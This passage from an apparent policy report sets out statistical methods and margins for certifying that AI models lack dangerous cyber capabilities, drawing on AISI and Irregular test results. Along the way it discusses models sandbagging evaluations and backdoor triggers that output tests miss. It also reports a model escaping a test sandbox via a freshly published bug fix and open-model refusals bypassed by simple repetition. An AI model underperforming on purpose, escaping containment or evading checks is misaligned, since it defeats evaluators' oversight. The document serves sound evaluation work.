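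Changing the model is a stronger check because Mahran's theorem doesn't cover it. Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform, and scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the skill. Taylor and Bloom report that when the auditing-game researchers tried a similar method on Cedar and Oak after the game, the effect was much weaker and less reliable. Training on a correct demonstration worked on both models.

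A certifier should therefore include such training and rely on the higher score. If the score rises far more than it does for comparable models, someone should find out why before release, even if the new score is still below the threshold. If no good demonstrations exist, or the tester cannot train the model, the certificate depends on the assumption that the model was trying, and the certifier should state that assumption in it.

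## Calculating what a clean result proves

Even if a model tries its hardest, a test with no successes is compatible with a range of success rates. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average will usually fail every attempt in a test of a few hundred. The range narrows as the number of attempts increases.

### Zero successes in n attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that still fits a clean result reasonably well, the tester sets this chance at 5% and solves for p:

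> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 300 attempts without a success can claim with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below about 1%. This means that a model with a rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

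A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the 300-attempt test 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). If people then made a million similar attempts after release, they would succeed about 1,000 times. To support a claim that a million attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, the tester would need about 3 million attempts without a success.

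A single attacker can also retry. AISI paid $10 per attempt for its 50-million-token runs. At that price, the amateur attacker described in the cyber safety case template, who has a budget of $1,000, could afford 100 attempts. If the true success rate were 1% per attempt, that attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tests of whole cyberattacks usually involve far fewer than 300 attempts, because each can take hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten full-budget runs each by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the simulated network The Last Ones, and neither model finished the attack. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Some older models had five full-budget runs, which are compatible with a rate of up to 45%. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, which is more informative than its count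 of zero finished attacks.

A clean result is even harder to interpret without the number of attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but not how many times it tried. At 95% confidence, its success rate could be as high as 63% if it failed three times, or 22% if it failed 12 times.

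### How far a clean result should move belief

The likelihood ratio measures how much a clean result should change a regulator's opinion. It compares how probable the result would be under two hypotheses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to sets of adversarial prompts, where the "harm rate" is how often the model gives a harmful answer. That rate depends partly on how willing the model is to refuse, but the same arithmetic works for how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task.

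> likelihood ratio = [(1 − rate if risky) ÷ (1 − rate if acceptable)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the clean result is no evidence, and a ratio of 0.1 means that it cuts the odds that the model is risky to a tenth of what they were. Kaur mostly sets the acceptable rate at half the risky rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the risky rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean result gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. For someone who began with even odds, this lowers the probability that the model is risky from 50% to about 7%. For a rarer harm, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%.

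Kaur also uses the rule of three to calculate that 299 prompts are enough for a 1% rate, by the standard that a model with that rate should pass less than 5% of the time. This standard is weaker than it may sound, because 299 clean prompts do not distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate very well. The likelihood ratio is 0.22, so someone who began with even odds between the two rates would still see an 18% chance that the model had the 1% rate.

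### The boundary between common and rare harms

The formula can also be turned round to give the number of trials. If τ is the likelihood ratio that the regulator requires, p is the risky rate and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of p, then:

> n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p(1 − r)]

The table gives Kaur's results for r = 0.5. The second row uses the simpler 5% standard.

| Claim after a clean result | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
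|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of risk fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A risky model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of risk fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of risk fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing a risky model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is risky, Kaur's rule requires the last row. A regulator who was already suspicious of the model would need more evidence than that.

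Any tester has a limit on the number of trials, N. Putting that limit into the formula gives the lowest harm rate about which a clean result can be informative:

> lowest rate ≈ −ln τ ÷ [N(1 − r)]

At rates above this boundary, a test of practical size is enough, and the developer can calculate that size in advance. This part of Kaur's argument contradicts critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. At rates below the boundary, no clean result from N independent trials can meet the standard, however varied the prompts. If the test has 100,000 trials and only needs to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000.

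Kaur does not claim that any chemical or biological danger falls below that line, since nobody has good measurements of the rates. For a danger that might, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. A more sensitive scoring rule can also help, because it raises the measured rate by counting borderline answers that a less sensitive rule misses.

Kaur's comparison between a clean result and a single failure depends on the harm rate assumed for a risky model. If that rate is 1%, 520 clean prompts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as 520 prompts with one harmful answer. But both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a risky model should have given about five harmful answers. A single harmful answer counts against the model only when the risky rate is below about 0.27%. This reasoning applies to claims about rates. One verified success is enough to refute a claim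 that the model cannot do something.

### Why a more discriminating test beats a larger one

A success rate depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur therefore replaces the two rates with q₁, the chance that one run of the test brings out the harm if the model is risky, and q₀, the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable:

> likelihood ratio after n clean runs = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

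In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign gives a ratio of 0.11. A passive benchmark that separates harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If another campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models but also 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one of the first kind. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a test is informative.

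For a capability certificate, q₀ should be close to zero, because a model can't demonstrate a skill it lacks unless it cheats or the scoring is faulty. The strength of the evidence from a clean result then depends almost entirely on q₁. If a test finds the skill in 90% of the models that have it, one clean run lowers the probability that a model has the skill from 50% to about 9%. If the test finds it in only 20% of them, the probability falls only to about 44%.

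To measure q₁, the tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the skill. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the skill. A password-locked model could serve as the control if the tester allows for how easily such models can be unlocked. The control will also make the test look better than it is if the tested model sandbags and the control does not.

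### Testing a claim that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer chooses a threshold, p₀, and starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at least that high. The developer may reject this assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely in testing that the result would be improbable for a model at the threshold.

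Such a test can also fail a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. Its statistical power is the chance that it supports the claim when the claim is true. With a threshold of 1% and 299 attempts, a single success fails the model. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time, but one with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. If the tester planned 473 attempts and allowed one success, a model with a true rate of 1% would still wrongly pass just under 5% of the time, while the model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 92% of the time. Allowing a success makes sense only if the developer is claiming that success is rare.

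Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test, which updates the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees. For example, suppose a tester wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction. A fixed-length test needs 628 attempts and allows two successes. A standard sequential test can stop after 326 attempts if all of them fail, and one success adds about 254 more.

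The tester has to choose the stopping rule in advance, because stopping when the results look good would invalidate the calculation. The calculation is also invalid, without adjustment, if the tester picks prompts in response to earlier answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes a method for both cases. It uses e-values, running measures of evidence that seldom become large by chance, whichever prompts the tester chooses and whenever the tester stops.

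Testing for many capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one of them. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten dangerous skills, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one such error is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten tests and a 1% threshold, each test would need 528 clean attempts instead of 299. The other correction, named after Simes, ranks the results and applies a less strict standard to all but the strongest.

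Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from tests too small for the thresholds implied by the policy claims made alongside them. The models may still lack the capabilities in question.

Kaur found a similar weakness in eight public test suites. None had the conventional 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench had 23% power, and the largest suite had 59%. But comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate, and seven of the eight suites had at least the 299 prompts needed to set that limit at 1%.

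### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

The calculations above also assume that people will use the model much as the testers did. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, examines what happens when they don't. One example is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, bought by someone who drives only in a snowy region.

The main theorem concerns a tester who sees only the model's outputs on randomly drawn test inputs:

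1. Take a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except when an input contains some trigger.
2. The trigger appears in a small fraction ε of the test inputs, but in a larger fraction δ of the inputs after release.
3. The chance that m test inputs all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ.
4. When they all miss it, the tester has the same evidence about both models and cannot tell which one is unsafe.
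5. The real risks of the two models differ by at least δL, where L is the extra harm per triggered input, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

> expected error for at least one of the models ≥ (δL ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of test inputs and 50% of real ones, and always causes harm (L = 1). With 100 test inputs, the expected error is at least 11 percentage points for one of the models, whatever statistical method the tester uses. With 3,000 inputs, this minimum falls to 0.6 points, because the tester will probably have seen the trigger. Srivastava calculates that 2,996 inputs give a 95% chance of seeing a trigger that appears in 0.1% of them, using the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

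A second theorem covers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered without a pattern, adapting this way does not help, and the chance of finding one in m attempts is at most mε. In a third result, someone with a secret cryptographic key can produce triggers at will, but a tester without the key cannot find one in any practical amount of time. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

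These are worst-case results, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary trained models behave this way. The theorems require the unsafe model to be indistinguishable from the safe one whenever the trigger is absent. A latent skill usually leaves more traces, since a model that can attack a defended network will probably be good at programming too. Real triggers also tend to have a pattern, and a tester who thinks of snow can test in it. The limits do not apply in the same way to someone who can inspect the model's internal activity and sample its real use. The results are a stronger reason not to rely on output tests to find a deliberately planted backdoor than to expect a hidden skill in any particular model.

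### Estimating rare behaviour from less extreme cases

If an outcome comes in degrees, a tester may be able to estimate the probability of a rare extreme without waiting for it to occur by chance. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues do this in stages in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of the final outcome. For instance, if four stages each keep the top tenth, the final outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

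Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models gave extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. On open models, they also measured extreme repetition. The estimates apply to an artificial set of prompts built with a second language model, and changing the second model changes the results. Eshra and colleagues caution against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to bring out a behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest 1% and 0.1% of 1,000 queries to the riskiest 0.001%, which is one query in a deployment of 100,000. The forecasts were accurate for several kinds of behaviour, including giving out dangerous chemical information, but they can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.

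Kaur acknowledges that adaptive methods might move the boundary for rare harms and calls this the most important open question about the two main theorems. Methods that work in stages seem best suited to tasks with measurable partial progress, such as the steps of a network attack. They help less when a model shows no sign of a skill until it succeeds.

### When every trial repeats the same failure

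Independence between attempts is the assumption most likely to be wrong in a capability test. If every attempt uses the same poor prompt or inadequate token budget, they can all fail for that reason, and running more of them won't show whether the model lacks the skill.

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so, as AISI pointed out, the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI later reported that a newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A token limit can also hide a skill. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

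An invented example shows how a large number of trials can mislead. A tester gives a model 300 attempts at a network attack that takes about 80 actions. After 50 actions, the scaffold deletes the oldest part of the record, including a password that the model stole near the start and needs at the end. All 300 attempts fail. The tester calculates that the success rate is below 1%, which is correct for this scaffold. A second tester gives the same model a scaffold that keeps a summary of the deleted material, and the model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts.

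Both results are accurate. The bound applies to the model together with its scaffold, budget and prompts, so it sets no limit on what the model can do with different ones. Combining the results would give a success rate of 2.5% (8 out of 320), which describes neither setup.

A shared flaw also limits how much evidence repetition can provide. Suppose the first tester had thought there was a 20% chance that the scaffold had a flaw serious enough to make every attempt fail, and that a model with the skill would otherwise succeed 40% of the time. The chance that such a model would fail all n attempts is:

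> 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6ⁿ

The probability that a model with the skill fails every attempt is 0.205 after 10 attempts and 0.2 after 300, and more attempts cannot lower it further. A model without the skill would always fail, so this probability is also the likelihood ratio. If the odds were even before testing, the probability that the model has the skill is 17% after either 10 or 300 attempts, so the last 290 add almost no evidence. If the tester instead made 10 attempts with each of three scaffolds whose flaws were independent, the ratio would be 0.205³, or about 0.009, and the probability would fall below 1% after 30 attempts in total.

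Kaur therefore insists that testers state what counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each to the last answer, has completed one campaign rather than 100 trials. An independent repetition would start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Partial dependence matters as well. If a benchmark's authors write 25 variations of each prompt and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 3.4:

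> effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (group size − 1) × correlation]

By this measure, 300 such prompts provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, which would raise the upper limit on the success rate from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur treats the correction as approximate and recommends using a statistical model of the groups to calculate the final figure.

A published example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can estimate the proportion of problem prompts but not the proportion of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would encounter.

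Using different operators and scaffolds helps only if they do not share a flaw. Three scaffolds written by one team may all omit a tool that nobody on the team thought of. The calculation for three independent flaws is then too optimistic. No formula can estimate that risk from the failed attempts alone, because they would look the same whether or not the missing tool mattered.

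## Setting a safety margin and an expiry date

A statistical bound holds for a model under the conditions of its test, and those conditions soon go out of date. After release, people write better software for the model, share tricks for using it and often pay less for each attempt. A developer can allow for this by requiring a gap between the tested level and the threshold, called a safety margin, and by giving the certificate an expiry date. The size of the margin and how long the certificate lasts depend on how fast these conditions are likely to change.

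### How a fixed model becomes more dangerous

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers combined "offensive agent frameworks", which are scaffolds meant for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or model access from illegal resellers. They exploited no new flaws, but their attacks were faster, more persistent and cheap to run. Some of the rise may be due to newer models, but a good framework can also make an old model more useful to an attacker.

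A developer may add tools to a model after testing it. Web access matters especially because it lets the model use information that nobody had published when the developer trained it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to run code outside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The model searched the sandbox software's public source code and found a bug fix that the software's programmers had merged 55 minutes before the test began, so the same model tested a day earlier would have had no fix to read. The fix pointed to a flaw in the installed version, and the model completed the attack five hours after the merge. The corrected software shipped four days later.

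When a model becomes cheaper to run, an attacker can afford more attempts or longer ones. Techniques also spread, so thousands of people can copy a prompt that took one expert weeks to find.

A stronger model needs its own tests, and its arrival does not make an older model's certificate wrong. It can still affect the older model indirectly, for example by writing a better scaffold for it or producing demonstrations for fine-tuning. Trends in AI progress are therefore a poor guide to how long one model's certificate should last. AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for cyber capabilities compares successive models under a low token limit and with a simple scaffold. It mostly measures the arrival of stronger models and leaves out much of what can make an older model more capable.

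### How developers have set margins

The first margins used training compute and calendar time. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The company committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because the buffer was larger than the testing interval, training could continue while the tests ran.

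Other companies chose different testing intervals. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

These rules were easy to check but a poor measure of what could happen after release. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so a single good scaffold could use up most or all of a sixfold buffer on the tasks it suited. The calendar rule is also flawed, because three months with a major new agent framework count the same as three months in which little happens. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure improvements in elicitation.

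The rules that replaced these rely more on judgement. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule would have pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also asked staff to forecast informally how much the results would rise with more training and elicitation before the next full round. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind promised regular tests with "alert thresholds" but set no fixed interval. OpenAI's April 2025 version called for a new assessment after particular events, such as a decision to let users fine-tune a model or to publish its weights.

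The newer rules fit the problem better, but they make it harder for an outsider to tell when a test is overdue. They also depend on forecasts, which can be badly wrong even when specialists make them. According to Engadget, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, but two did.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max combined a forecast with a number that outsiders could check. Its six-month projection stayed well below the 20-hour time horizon that METR still considered safe. The projection also covered OpenAI's future models, so it probably included more than enough margin for the model METR had tested.

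### A margin for falling prices

The effect of lower prices is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an attacker can spend $80 on one attempt and the model costs $2 per million tokens, so the attacker can buy 40 million tokens. If the price falls fourfold within a year, to $0.50 per million, the same $80 will buy 160 million. A certificate meant to last a year therefore needs tests that allow 160 million tokens per attempt.

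> tokens to test = (attacker's budget ÷ today's price per token) × (yearly price fall)^(years of validity)

| Certificate lasts | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt at today's price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57 million | $113 |
| 6 months | 80 million | $160 |
| 1 year | 160 million | $320 |
| 2 years | 640 million | $1,280 |

The fourfold fall is an assumption, but $2 per million tokens is realistic because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million.

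The formula can also give an expiry date. Suppose the tester can afford only 100 million tokens per attempt, 2.5 times what the attacker can buy today. At the assumed rate, token prices will fall by a factor of 2.5 in about eight months, so the certificate should lapse then. It could instead lapse as soon as $80 buys more than 100 million tokens, which would protect the public if prices fell faster than expected.

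A developer who cannot afford the longer runs could require a lower score instead. In AISI's example, each doubling of tokens adds 5.4 percentage points, so a fourfold increase, or two doublings, would add about 11. If the threshold were 20%, the model would have to score below about 9% at 40 million tokens to receive a one-year certificate. This is riskier than running the longer test because it assumes that the curve keeps the same slope beyond the tested budget.

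The calculation covers only price, but a better scaffold can also reduce the number of tokens a task needs, as OpenAI found when it changed two settings on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Even if a new scaffold only halved the tokens needed for an attack, the token budget for the one-year test would have to rise from 160 million to the equivalent of 320 million tokens with the old scaffold. The attacker might also split the cheaper tokens into four separate attempts of 40 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the overall chance would rise to about 19%.

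Attackers' budgets can change too. Someone with stolen access may pay almost nothing, and a criminal group that profits from one attack can spend more on the next. The formula also ignores speed. Defenders have time to notice an attack that takes 15 hours, but faster chips could shorten the attack without changing the number of tokens. It also leaves out new tools and skilled people who can steer the model past the point where it would otherwise have stopped.

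Some factors might offset part of the attacker's gain. The developer of an old model may not lower its price, and defenders may fix the flaws that the model can exploit. But shrinking the margin in anticipation of them would be unwise.

### When to test again

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but a major change can make a certificate unsafe well before then. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute lists three kinds of event that should prompt another test:

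- **The model passes the previous state of the art.** General benchmarks can show this during training or after release.
- **The developer changes the system significantly.** It might update the model, specialise it for a field, lengthen the text it can read at once, connect it to web search or other software, or let customers fine-tune it.
- **Someone outside the company makes a significant advance.** Examples are a new agent framework, a new way to draw out skills and a new way around safeguards.

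The institute presented this approach as more sophisticated than the one it was using at the time. Its list predates February 2025 but still covers most of the ways a fixed model can become more dangerous. The list omits a large fall in price, which would be worth adding.

A developer knows about its own changes in advance, so it can test before making them. Outside advances are harder to handle, because someone has to notice them and decide whether they matter, and a group that finds a powerful new technique may keep it private. An expiry date is most useful in such cases, since it requires a new test even if nobody has reported a reason for one.

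The certificate also needs to state what happens when it expires. If customers keep full access while the developer arranges new tests, the expiry date does little to reduce risk. The developer could suspend the riskiest uses, such as long autonomous hacking sessions, until the results are in. The new test should use the best current scaffold and tools, because repeating the original test would mostly confirm the original result.

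### Which version the certificate covers

A product name can refer to more than one set of weights, because developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may supply a later one under the same name. AISI first reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed it in 6 of 10 attempts with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

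Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at this task. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of about 50%, their results would differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not, and this is stronger evidence of improvement. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model, even without a new release.

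The two checkpoints had different weights, so this was not a latent skill in a fixed model. But a certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have seemed to cover both. A certificate should name the exact checkpoint and lapse when the developer replaces it.

The same question arises when a government tests a model shortly before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released it in mid-November. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-deployment version and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards. Tighter safeguards do not remove a skill from the weights, but the developer should confirm whether it also changed the weights before anyone applies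 the test result to the public version.

### GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets

In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a benchmark built from real software and devices. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its observed capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

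In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised its hardened network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI's test differed from Irregular's in several ways, so these results don't necessarily mean that Irregular missed a major skill in GPT-6 Astra.

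| | Irregular's FrontierCyber test | AISI's Zero Energy test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Individual real products, such as databases, browsers and phones | One small simulated company network |
| Planted flaws | None | None |
| Defences | Generally the products' own, with the browser's content sandbox switched off | Single sign-on, a dedicated administrator's workstation, protected internal traffic and automated endpoint protection, but no security staff |
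| Starting access | Depended on the challenge | A machine on the network without login credentials, plus unintended access to internal systems |
| Budget | Not stated | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success |
| GPT-6 Astra's result | 86 of 226 challenges | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Irregular and AISI seem to mean different things by "hardened". Irregular does not define "fully hardened", but it grouped its challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved none in the highest group, called Elite. AISI's network followed many standard defensive practices. A network may be easier to attack than a single well-defended product, because it has many possible routes in and the attacker needs only one. Predicted difficulty is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, since GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

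An error in the router's configuration let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. According to Help Net Security, they could then reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise". Its design review had missed the error, Diario TI reports. The models had no internet access and still had to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research division's administrator account. But the runs did not show whether the models could have got in from outside.

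Nobody was watching the simulated network or responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked poorly on the simulated machines. The software's security updates dated from before September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

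Irregular's assessment gives no token budget or time limit, so it is hard to tell whether the model failed the Elite challenges because it lacked the skill or ran out of tokens. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days.

### How much was latent skill

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same range, and it failed every time. If it had the same unintended access, the router error alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded. Irregular had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled with hardened targets and with tasks that required sustained reasoning. Because two testers found similar limits by different methods, it is more plausible that the model really lacked the skill.

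According to Thesis9, AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A certificate based on the model's failures would therefore need an early expiry date. A good retest would give GPT-5.6 Sol a description of the methods that the Astra models invented, to see whether a weaker model can use methods it could not find itself.

Results from different dates also need careful comparison. On FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's first report and 34 of 226 in the later one, a rise from about 10% to 15%. The benchmark had changed between the reports, so this rise is not good evidence that people had learned to get better results from the model.

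The difference between GPT-6 Astra's September and December results seems to come mainly from the tests. Irregular's results already showed much of the skill that Zero Energy required. The model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and had succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 long attack scenarios. Neither organisation reported that a new scaffold or a lower price had improved the model between the two tests.

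Some latent skill probably remained. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Irregular's challenges may have given GPT-6 Astra less reason or less time to do this. But the two tests differed in targets, starting access and budget, so nobody can calculate from them how much skill was latent. Measuring that would require running the same checkpoint on both sets of targets with the same budget. AISI plans to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should at least show how much the unintended access helped.

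Irregular did not present its finding as a certificate, and OpenAI had already said in August that it could not rule out its highest cyber rating, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra. If someone had used the September report to certify that the model "cannot compromise hardened networks", they would have had to withdraw the claim in December. A claim that the model had solved none of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges under Irregular's conditions would still be true.

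AISI described its results as conservative and "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is fair for what the models could do on that network, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might make them faster or help them with a harder version. A real company could still be harder to break into. The router error and the lack of an active security team made the simulated attack easier, and Zero Energy also had none of the cloud systems that a real network may have.

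### Why expiry fails once the weights are public

When a certificate expires, the developer of a closed model can restrict it, add safeguards or withdraw it. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone may already have a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private systems where nobody can monitor them. Bans and filters work only while someone controls access to the model. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal.

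This permanence also has benefits. Researchers and businesses can rely on an open model because its developer cannot change or discontinue it, and they can run it without sending data to another company. But permanence also makes an expiry date unenforceable. Defenders can learn from a new test that the model has become more dangerous, but they cannot remove it from an attacker's computer.

The margin at publication therefore has to cover the whole period in which people might use the model. If prices kept falling fourfold each year, the attacker with $80 could buy about 2.6 billion tokens after three years and 41 billion after five. At today's price, a tester would spend about $5,000 on one attempt of the three-year size and $82,000 on one of the five-year size. These figures account only for cheaper tokens. Better scaffolds and further training would require a larger margin. At some point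 the forecast becomes too uncertain to justify any certificate, however much the developer spends on tests.

Open models also limit what an expiry date on a closed model can achieve. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on its individual hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Running GLM-5.2 for 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46, against about $85 for Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones overall, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.6 after six months, attackers could still have used an open model with similar skills for many tasks. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

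Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months, then retest it using the scaffolds and techniques that people had invented in the meantime. The retest would include fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. If the results had moved much closer to the threshold, the developer could keep the weights private. It would have to secure the weights before the trial began, because theft during the trial would defeat this precaution.

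## Deciding when a dangerous skill cannot be ruled out

Even after a good retest, a model may score too high to be called harmless but too low to prove that it has the dangerous skill. The certifier must then test further, treat the model as capable, limit access to it or refuse release.

### What speaks for each choice

Further testing makes sense if a result could arrive soon and change the decision. Anthropic uses "rule-out" tests to show that a model is below a threshold. It needs "rule-in" tests to show that a model is above the threshold, and these are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. A developer could spend months on such a trial and finish after a newer model has replaced the one being tested.

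Treating the model as capable means giving it the protections it would need if it had crossed the threshold. The developer does not have to settle whether the model has the skill, and can remove the protections if later tests rule out the skill. Until then, the protections inconvenience legitimate users and may be unnecessary.

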